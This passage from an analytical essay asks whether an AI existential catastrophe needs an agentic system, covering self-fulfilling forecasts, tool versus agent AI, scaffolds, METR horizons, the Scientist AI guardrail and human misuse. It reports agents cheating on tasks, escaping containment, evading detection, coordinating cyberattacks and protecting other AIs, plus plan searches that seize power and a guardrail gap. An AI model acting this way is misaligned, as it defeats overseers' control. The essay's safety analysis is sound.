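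Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its real beliefs, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. They prove that when reports do affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score is generally not self-confirming, meaning that it doesn't match the probabilities that result from making it. In their simulations, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 per cent. For questions with two possible answers, they show how to design a rule that keeps the best report as close as desired to a self-confirming one, provided that the forecaster's influence is limited, but they prove that no rule can do this for three or more answers. Even a self-confirming report can be harmful, as the 95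 per cent forecast is.

### Which training methods reward influence

Whether a real system would favour the 95 per cent forecast depends on how engineers train it. Ordinary supervised learning treats the outcomes in the training data as fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for causing them. If engineers keep retraining the bank forecaster on recent data, it may settle on one of the two self-confirming forecasts. Its starting point and depositors' reactions will determine which one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is well behaved. Retraining doesn't search for the stable model with the lowest error.

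Reinforcement learning does search for it if the reward is the forecast's score. The system tries different forecasts, receives a score for each after depositors have reacted, and learns to repeat the ones that scored best. It can do this without representing the depositors.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that population-based training can be a less obvious source of the same incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive. In population-based training, engineers run many learners side by side and regularly replace the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Each learner may be myopic, but the replacement process compares results over a longer period, so it favours learners whose influence made their later tasks easier.

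Their simplest test gives an agent two actions, one of which earns more immediately but lowers the next reward by a larger amount. An agent that cares only about the immediate reward should take that action. But when population-based training added an outer process of selection among agents, such agents often learned to give up the immediate gain for the sake of the next reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced the same behaviour without any outer process. In a simulated recommender, strong outer selection improved performance partly by changing the users. Moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step prevented the problem in these tests, because the learner was no longer affected by its own earlier actions. The results show that the incentive can operate without anyone intending it, but the environments were too small to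 show how strong it is in a commercial system.

Ordinary business decisions could have the same effect as population-based training. Suppose a company runs ten copies of the bank forecaster in ten towns. Five settle on forecasting a 50 per cent chance of a run and five on 95 per cent, and all ten are accurate. If managers keep the copies with the lowest prediction losses, which are those at 95 per cent, and install them everywhere, ten banks will each face a 95 per cent chance of a run. This can happen without any copy preferring one outcome to another, and the managers may think they have only chosen the better forecaster. Moving copies between towns each week wouldn't help, because each forecast affects its own outcome within the week. Scoring only forecasts that stay secret until the week is over would remove the incentive to influence outcomes, but the system would then learn to predict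 what happens when nobody reads its forecasts.

A predictor counts as an agent when it selects forecasts because of the outcomes they will bring about, and an experiment could distinguish this from mere accuracy. Suppose the forecaster has settled at 95 per cent, and reassuring news then begins to calm depositors more, so that a forecast of 2 per cent would also be self-fulfilling, with a lower expected loss of about 0.10. A system that merely fits its data would stay at 95 per cent, because that forecast is still accurate, while one that selects forecasts by score would move to 2 per cent once it had a chance to discover the change. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of test for agency. By their reasoning, the agent may be the forecaster together with the process that retrains or replaces it, even if each frozen copy only predicts.

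An agent of this kind could cause a banking crisis while planning only one week ahead. To threaten humanity's future, it would need a much longer scoring period, influence over far more than one bank, and enough skill to steer people's reactions through many forecasts in a row. A predictor with all of these would be a competent sequential agent, even if its developers didn't call it one, so it would not be a counterexample to the strict claim.

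## Whether useful systems can stay tools

If only competent sequential agents could cause an existential catastrophe, the obvious precaution would be to build powerful systems that supply information and leave every action to people. That would help only if people kept the systems in that form and the information was safe to act on.

### Tool AI and the case against it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this proposal in 2012 in a critique of Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he criticises the institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it,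 and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as starting with the same calculation, which finds the action that would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows the user the result, including what the action would probably cause and which alternatives scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software, and he expected advanced general AI to take the form of tools by default. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive. But his proposal doesn't limit how far into the future the calculation can extend, so a tool could compare the effects of two policies over fifty years.

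Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. His economic argument is that people who approve each action soon become the slowest part of the process, and that a firm gains more by removing them as the machine improves. Suppose a trading decision takes the machine one second and the person who checks it another. A faster machine can at most double the firm's speed, because the check still takes a second. Once the machine needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person would make each decision eleven times faster.

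The person may also stop improving the machine's results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Branwen writes that by about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who only approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to judge them, like drivers who always follow the satnav. Most customers also want a task done for them rather than advice on how to do it, so a car that drives them somewhere is more useful to them than an app that tells them where to turn. YouTube has already replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them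 to remain.

Branwen's technical argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to do next. For example, a technician looking for a break in a cable with 1,024 sections can find it in ten measurements if she picks each one after seeing the last result, because each measurement halves the search. If she must choose every measurement in advance, she needs to test all 1,023 joints to be sure of finding it. Branwen collects many similar cases from machine learning, in which a system chooses which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on or which experiment to run. He adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. That holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and a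 long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile.

The economic argument gives a better reason than the technical one to expect dangerous agents. Most of the decisions in the technical argument happen inside a computation and take moments. A network that chooses which corner of a photograph to examine makes a sequence of decisions, but money and freedom from correction would not help it. Running experiments in the world is closer to what people fear, although a laboratory can limit what the system may order and for how long. The technical argument therefore makes it likely that capable systems will make many small decisions, but it doesn't show that they need long-term goals. The economic argument applies directly to the systems that companies would trust with bank accounts and factories.

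### Many bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that general intelligence doesn't have to take the form of an agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a part. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can eventually do anything people ask of it. A translation service could be far better than any human and still be safe. It might draw on very broad knowledge of the world, but its job ends when the text is finished. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that agents would be useful products in this picture but not central to it.

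In the report, Drexler also answers Branwen's point about slow humans. People can guide or monitor a process without taking part in its fast loop. At a company, AI services could design and test thousands of components overnight, and engineers could choose among the finished designs in the morning. Drexler considers this oversight valuable because the engineers know what the company wants. He sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which are rarer and don't need to be made in milliseconds.

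He pays particular attention to how developers score advice. Suppose a planning service can recommend one of two treatments. Treatment A works for 90 per cent of the patients who take it, but only 30 per cent agree to take it after an honest description. Treatment B works for 60 per cent, and a flattering description persuades 80 per cent to accept. The share of all patients helped is

A: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

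B: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48.

A service trained to help as many patients as possible will learn to recommend B and to flatter. If developers instead score each treatment only by how well it works once a patient has taken it, A scores 90 per cent against B's 60, and persuasion doesn't affect the result. Drexler concludes that good advice doesn't require a system that manipulates its clients. But he adds that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages, since a firm that sells treatments cares about the 80 per cent of patients who accept B.

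People can connect services, which is an obvious weakness of the services model. One service might forecast demand for a retailer, another set its prices and a third order its stock. If a program passes results between them all day and managers keep whichever settings raise profits, the connected system chooses actions one after another for their effect on profit, even though no single service does. Drexler argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent with one goal, and a loose collection certainly need not be. But he also writes that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

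Drexler doesn't claim that services would prevent anyone from building dangerous agents. He acknowledges in his report that services could make such agents easier to develop and could empower bad actors. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated", and its writer expects that anyone who can build well-behaved systems from tools could build badly behaved ones by the same methods. Drexler hopes that agents would arrive in a world that already had very capable services to defend it, but his model can't guarantee that the services would come first.

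### Plans that people carry out without understanding

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI risk researcher, discussed a system that would only output plans. Yudkowsky thought this would remove little of the danger, because he believed the danger came from the search for plans that work. He argued that a search strong enough to find a way around every obstacle to a difficult goal would treat people as obstacles too, whoever carried out the plan. Ngo thought some systems of this kind could be safe, because a system might be very good at working out how to achieve a goal without wanting to achieve it.

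Suppose a health ministry asks such a system for a plan to end malaria within ten years. The system returns thousands of pages of orders for laboratories, contracts for software and instructions for clinics. Officials check that each step is legal and affordable, but nobody understands why the plan as a whole should work.

Yudkowsky's worry can arise with this system, which scores each candidate plan by the probability that malaria will be gone in ten years. The biggest threat to the programme might be a future government that cancels it. If an ordinary plan has a 60 per cent chance of success, and one that quietly makes the country's hospitals and payments dependent on the programme has an 85 per cent chance, the search returns the second. That plan includes steps to gain and keep power, even though no part of the system wants power, because those steps make success more likely. An agent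 with a long horizon would take them for the same reason.

Ngo's side can reply that a system that doesn't want malaria to end has no reason to defend its plan. An official could ask what would happen if the ministry tried to stop after six years, and the system would answer as accurately as it had answered the first question. The ministry could also ask for plans that a later government can cancel, and accept the lower chance of success. An agent committed to the programme would have a motive to mislead the official about what would happen if the ministry tried to stop and about which plans could be cancelled.

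This advantage depends on what the search covers. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion, describes a system that looks for the cheapest way to end a patient's disease. The system predicts that a sufficiently horrifying report will drive the patient to suicide, which ends the disease at no cost, so it writes that report. The writer discussing this example thinks that a real tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it. If the malaria system chooses its wording for its effect on officials, Ngo's distinction between finding a plan and promoting one no longer holds. If it doesn't, the officials can protect themselves by asking questions, but in the malaria example they carry out the plan without understanding it and may not know what to ask.

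A plan can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it never acts. If this plan led to permanent disempowerment, the case would count against the strict claim, because the machine learning system produced a single output and people did everything else, but it would fit the wide claim, because the ministry used the plan to steer events toward a goal.

But the example assumes a system that is almost impossibly good at planning ahead. A plan this long would probably fail, because each step has a small chance of going wrong. Suppliers fail, mosquitoes adapt and voters change their minds. The ministry would do much better if it reported back after every surprise and asked for a new plan. It would then be carrying messages between the system and the world, and each answer would change the situation the system faced next. A very good planner might even recommend that the ministry let it act directly.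 *Tools want to become agents* points out that a plan has to make the best use of the user's resources, and that the most effective of these may be the AI itself.

### How a model becomes a sequential decision-maker

The change from tool to agent takes surprisingly little programming. A language model takes in text and returns text. A developer writes an ordinary program around it, often called a scaffold, that puts a goal and a list of available tools into the text and asks the model for its next action. The program performs the action, for example by running a command or opening a web page. It adds the result to the text and asks again. If h is the text so far, a the action and o the result, one turn of the loop is

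a = model(h), then h becomes h + a + o.

The model's weights stay the same, but the text it receives now includes a record of its earlier actions and their results. When the text grows too long, the scaffold can keep notes in a file and retrieve them later, which gives the system a memory that outlasts any single answer. Each action changes the next input, so the model and scaffold together make sequential decisions even if the model alone only completes text. In Karnofsky's terms, the scaffold turns a tool into an agent by carrying out the action instead of showing the user the result.

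A scaffold doesn't make a weak model competent, and early scaffolded models could easily wander off task or repeat themselves. Developers therefore train models inside the loop with reinforcement learning and reward them when the whole task succeeds, so training assigns credit over a longer series of steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like whether or not its developers want an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. An operator can delete a scaffold in a minute, but the habits a model learns from months of training on long tasks are harder to remove.

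The organisation METR tracks the progress of AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent completes with a given reliability. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It doesn't mean the agent works alone for two hours, and it differs from the horizon set by a discount factor. METR estimates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks.

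According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR puts the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, down from about 14.5 hours before it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. Since 2023 the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 129 days (plausible range 104 to 158), a sevenfold increase each year. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR gives at least 16 hours, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

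These numbers have several limits. A system that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable for most work that nobody checks. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, and Metavert reports that the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons stays roughly constant as models improve. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that the agent had cheated in at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes. Many newer models have no published horizon. Few steps in a plan to gain power over people resemble a software task with a clear end and an automatic test.

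*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning first. Models such as GPT-5.5 were right about half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's twelve-hour horizon is 240 times as long. The models and tasks differ, so we can't confidently attribute most of that ratio to the loop. But a system that must answer immediately seems to be well behind one that can write, act and correct itself, as Branwen predicted.

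The market has also mostly gone the way he expected. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who leads the Scientist AI project, told Fortune (2026) that companies turn to agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck" and that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible". *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which Bengio posted in September 2026, describes a summer in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. People could still stop these agents, so the incidents were far from an existential catastrophe. But they make it hard to argue that useful AI systems will remain tools merely because tools are safer.

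### A predictor built to have no goals

The most developed attempt to keep a powerful system non-agentic is the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Because the system keeps several theories in play, it should avoid false confidence. Suppose someone asks whether a software patch will cause an outage. One theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, and another, with a probability of 10 per cent, puts it at 30 per cent. The combined estimate is

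0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 per cent. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report a risk thirty times lower.

The designers want the system to help human scientists, support research on how to build even more capable systems safely, and check the actions of agents that other people have built. They don't expect it to remain non-agentic without safeguards, so they propose several. The training objective stays fixed and never depends on how the system's answers affect the world. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. It can answer questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it cannot gain from self-fulfilling forecasts. The objective also has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it, whereas in reinforcement learning more power can produce better ways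 to exploit a faulty reward.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formal safety case. The researchers work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, and at several universities. Their training data separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, but most text enters as a record that somebody said something. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the society wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The aim is for the system to explain what people write, including their threats and ambitions, without learning to imitate it. The researchers worry more about imitation than Cohen and Hutter do, because they consider it a source of hidden goals. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the predictor in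 a wider set of safeguards, suggests that imitation of human drives might explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems.

The other main requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nobody rewards, ranks or selects predictors based on what happens after they answer. Engineers can't even choose between two saved versions by comparing how their forecasts turned out in use. In one of the paper's examples, published forecasts nudge a marker left or right along a line. If the setup is the same in both directions, a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the marker toward a point on the right must pull it equally toward the mirror-image point on the left, so it can't steer the marker to either. This protection is limited, because the predictor could still steer the marker to the middle, and few real situations are so symmetrical.

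The central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The researchers expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require the predictor to understate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. If forty answers all had to err in the same direction, and each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, all forty would do so about once in 1.1 trillion cases. The researchers expect C to be modest because training gives no signal that points toward harm.

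If C exists, the inequality takes only a few lines to prove, so the conclusion depends mainly on the two estimates. Errors in a trained network are rarely independent. One false belief, such as that a certain kind of program cannot reach the internet, could make all forty answers wrong at once. The result covers only harms that need many coordinated deviations, and it excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Nobody can check C or R until there is a system to measure. The paper specifies how a method for sorting facts from claims must behave but does not supply a finished one.

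When the predictor is in use, a guardrail has it estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, an increase of about 0.7 in log-odds. It would release one that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, an increase of about 0.1. A hundred answers in succession that each raised the log-odds by the same amount as this one could all pass, although together they would raise the probability from 0.1 to about 93 per cent. The researchers recognise this gap and separately assume that the whole series of answers from an ideal predictor contributes little risk. They also assume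 that withholding an answer is safe, which isn't true of a system that warns a hospital or an air traffic controller.

The same guardrail can supervise an agent by estimating the harm from each action the agent proposes. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment (2025)* raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent and costs about as much to run. One answer is that the predictor only makes estimates, so something else still has to do the work. LawZero's answer is to put any necessary agency into separate code that people can audit, and to use the predictor for the reasoning.

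That arrangement brings back the problem that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed. A short program could list thousands of actions, use the predictor to estimate each one's chance of reaching a goal, discard those that the guardrail blocks and carry out the best of the rest. The predictor would still have no preference about the result, but the combination would be a sequential agent as capable as its predictions allow. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 candidate actions are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful action in a thousand. About five would get through, and if harmful shortcuts tend to reach the goal faster, the program could easily choose one of them. The more actions it considers, the more of the guardrail's mistakes it will find. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover the safety of such scaffolds, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes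 agentic extensions as a subject of current research.

LawZero's published work from 2026 is thus a theoretical argument with proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. If the design works, it would show that a very capable predictor doesn't have to acquire goals of its own. Other companies could still build agents, and the commercial pressure that Bengio calls irresistible would apply to his customers too. He told Fortune that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero's safety case doesn't cover people who use honest predictions to cause harm.

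## People using non-agentic systems to cause catastrophe

An honest predictor with no goals of its own would answer a vaccine researcher and a terrorist equally well. A terrorist with a goal and a plan could use it to get the knowledge or skill he lacks. If this could lead to an existential catastrophe, then an AI existential catastrophe does not strictly require an AI agent, because the only agent involved would be a person.

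### A person who does the planning

Carlsmith looks for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness in a single machine, but these could be split between a machine and its user. In the usual paperclip thought experiment, a company tells a superintelligent agent to make as many paperclips as possible, and the agent works out that it would make more if people were out of the way. In a variation, the system solves production problems better than anyone alive, but only its owner understands power and what might threaten the system's work. He divides a bid for power into steps, gives the system one step at a time, decides when to hide and when to act, and buys more copies as his resources grow. Everyone else ends up permanently powerless, even though no machine planned beyond its current step.

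People have already used software in roughly this way. The team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, spent years on planning and intelligence work, and the worm ran without any understanding of its purpose. An intelligence service could use a far more capable system to break into foreign networks and spread false stories while its officers made every strategic judgement. But Stuxnet only damaged some centrifuges, so it is weak evidence that the same division of labour could bring down a civilisation.

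One objection is that the owner and the system together form an agent with all three properties, so the example still involves an agent. Defenders of the example can reply that the human's role matters in practice. Governments can use police, treaties and access controls against a human conspirator, whereas stopping a misaligned machine means solving new technical problems. Conspirators also have to communicate and move money, which leaves traces that a machine's internal reasoning doesn't, and a person can direct only so many systems at once.

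These differences matter for preventing a catastrophe, but they don't show that one could happen without an agent. The paperclip variation therefore counts against the strict claim but not the wide one.

One person can direct only so many systems, which supports the likelihood claim. If each system needs five strategic decisions a day and the owner can make a hundred good ones, he can run twenty systems. He could recruit more decision-makers, but that makes a leak more likely. The quickest way past the limit is to let the systems make the decisions, which turns them into agents. An ambitious conspirator therefore has the same reason as an ordinary company to prefer agents.

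Some people worry more about human-directed systems because they expect AI to become very capable well before it can plan for itself. That was a reasonable guess when the best language models mostly answered questions, but developers have since trained their most capable models to act over long tasks, so a conspirator no longer has to wait years for an agent. A non-agentic route to catastrophe now requires a tool that is dangerous even when similarly capable agents are available, and biological design tools are the most likely candidates.

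### Dangerous knowledge in any hands

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the debate over whether machines will escape control has distracted people from a more basic danger, which is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would provide, whether a human or a machine uses it. By ASI he means systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. A deep understanding of nature serves both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons.

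Nielsen tests the argument with the example of a doomsday cult member who asks an ASI for help starting a pandemic. He doubts that training systems to refuse would be enough, because armies, open-source groups and people who value unrestricted inquiry will disagree about what a system should refuse, and because the techniques for building a safe model also make an unsafe one cheaper to build. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model far more helpful with such requests.

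Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that some people do want to end the world. This Japanese cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders came to want an apocalypse and built chemical and biological weapons programmes to bring one about. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

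The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that institutions will adapt, as they have to thousands of earlier inventions. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and police can watch for suspicious behaviour. Nielsen expects this to work for a while but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capability. Even experts can fail to foresee such a jump. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

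Nielsen concludes that much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is counterproductive. He argues that it makes ASI easier to sell, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer, without making the world better at withstanding them. This conclusion seems too strong. While only a few companies have the most capable systems, training those systems to reliably refuse dangerous requests prevents most attackers from getting dangerous knowledge from them. This protection ends when someone releases an equally capable model without the refusals, but the delay could still be valuable.

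Nielsen's argument also applies less to ordinary deep learning systems than it first appears to. An ASI that can run experiments and act in the world is a competent sequential agent, or could easily become one. The argument shows that such a system doesn't have to rebel to be dangerous, but not that agents are unnecessary for a catastrophe. It applies to narrower tools only if they can produce equally dangerous knowledge. Nielsen also uses "existential risk" as shorthand for events that might kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction, and he acknowledges that his case rests partly on toy models and heuristic arguments.

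### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general form of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has invented one yet, but we don't know how to uninvent a technology if someone does.

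The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

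Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The survivors could recover from such an event. Bostrom also defines a stronger hypothesis, on which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. Only the stronger hypothesis bears directly on the strict claim, and a good argument for the weaker one may do little to support it.

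In the best-known example from "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. One person could then destroy a city, but civilisation would fall only if hundreds did so. A biological weapon that killed billions after a single release would need only one team, so it could be as great a threat even if it were much harder to make.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. If everyone could use the weapon, that would mean over 8,000 potential attackers. If only 10,000 specialists could, and they were no more destructive than anyone else, the expected number would be about

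10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

The number of people able to use a technology can matter more than the number who are malicious. An AI system that brought novices up to the level of specialists would increase the number able to use it, even if nobody's motives changed.

Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new size of the residual and the old one. The probability of that is

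log₁₀ 2 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.06.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical forum essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection works well against the nuclear example, which needs hundreds of attackers, but less well against a weapon that needs only one team. The essay also questions whether we must assume technological development will continue. Bostrom thinks stopping it would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, but he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones.

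Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor because it makes invention look random. He argues that researchers could map possible technologies and their dependencies, identify the black balls in advance and avoid drawing them. But the map itself might be dangerous. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that a physicist worked out a very simple bomb design after reading an interview in which the weapons designer Ted Taylor said that one existed.

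Nielsen also describes a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that capabilities which would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He doesn't claim to refute it, but he gives a reason why never having seen a black ball shouldn't reassure us. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, and most would find the idea absurd. Once their chemists understood magnesium, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. We can't tell from experience alone whether our world is similar.

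None of this requires AI, but a machine learning system could help someone find or use a black ball sooner, even if it only predicts the properties of molecules. Nobody has identified a black ball that could end humanity, however, so the hypothesis shows only that a counterexample to the strict claim is conceivable.

### What the evidence from biology shows

AI could increase biological risk in two ways. Chat models might help novices do what only trained people can do now, which would increase the number of potential attackers. Biological design tools, which are neural networks trained on biological data to predict or propose things such as protein structures, might let experts make something more harmful than anyone can make now. A design tool is much more like an ordinary deep learning system than a coding agent is.

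Official assessments have treated design tools as a growing concern rather than a present catastrophe. The US National Academies concluded in a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, that existing tools could design relatively simple things such as individual molecules but could not design a new virus. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, reported that reviewers had judged 23 per cent of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse, and that more than half of those were fully open source. Only 3 per cent of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These figures don't measure how much the tools would add to what a skilled attacker can already do.

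The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

The groups were about equal in size, so those percentages amount to four people and five. With so few successes, chance could hide a large effect in either direction. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out that the models nearly tripled a small chance of success. Developers have since released much more capable models.

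The trial also leaves open how much AI helps experts. A novice may fail because of poor laboratory technique, which better advice doesn't quickly fix. An expert already has the technique and may lack only a good design or the time to compare many designs. Few people have such skills, and by the calculation above few of them are likely to want a catastrophe, but a state programme or a well-funded cult could recruit several experts. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and restricting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored providers. Both measures would work against experts as well as novices, whether or not the attackers' software is an agent.

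Even a very successful attack might not be an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million alive, many of them in places the disease never reached. Nielsen replies that a death rate of 90 or 99 per cent would leave humanity appallingly vulnerable to further deaths from war and failed infrastructure. He is right that more deaths would follow the first wave, but the catastrophe would be existential only if the later losses were permanent. In the Sienickis' terms, Q, the chance of escaping all three endpoints after a catastrophe, would fall by an unknown amount.

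Mirror bacteria would be a more plausible route to extinction. They are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists think that immune defences would fail to recognise them, and that they could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Any human survivors might have no working ecosystem to rebuild in. In 2024, scientists who had been working toward mirror life joined others in warning of the danger and publicly abandoned the work. This gives some support to Ćirković's view that researchers can recognise a black ball before drawing it, although a warning to colleagues won't deter someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

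The evidence from biology therefore seriously challenges the likelihood claim. It challenges the strict claim less, because none of it shows that a design tool could enable an attack from which humanity would never recover.

### Dictatorship without an end

A permanent dictatorship would count as permanent disempowerment, even though the ruler and a few collaborators kept their power. To qualify, the regime would have to rule the whole world or be able to dominate the parts it didn't rule, and it would have to outlast its founders. A cruel government in one country does great harm, but it isn't an existential catastrophe while other countries remain free and its own people might one day replace it.

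History offers some grounds for hope. Groups with little power, such as slaves and colonised peoples, have gained rights partly because members of the ruling groups came to think their treatment was wrong. Ruling groups sometimes made large sacrifices as a result, as Britain did to end the slave trade. But moral pressure works on rulers who need other people's labour and consent. If machines do most of the work, ordinary people lose much of their bargaining power, and a ruler who has no realistic chance of being overthrown can ignore their opinions.

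An ordinary classifier could let a regime surveil its population with far fewer officers. If a regime in a country of 50 million people needs one officer to watch every 50 citizens, it needs a million officers. If a classifier instead scans everyone's messages and movements and flags one person in 10,000 each day, officers have 5,000 cases a day to review. A hundred officers can do that if each reviews 50 cases a day. The classifier has no goals and makes no plans, but with it the regime no longer needs most of the people who might have refused to take part.

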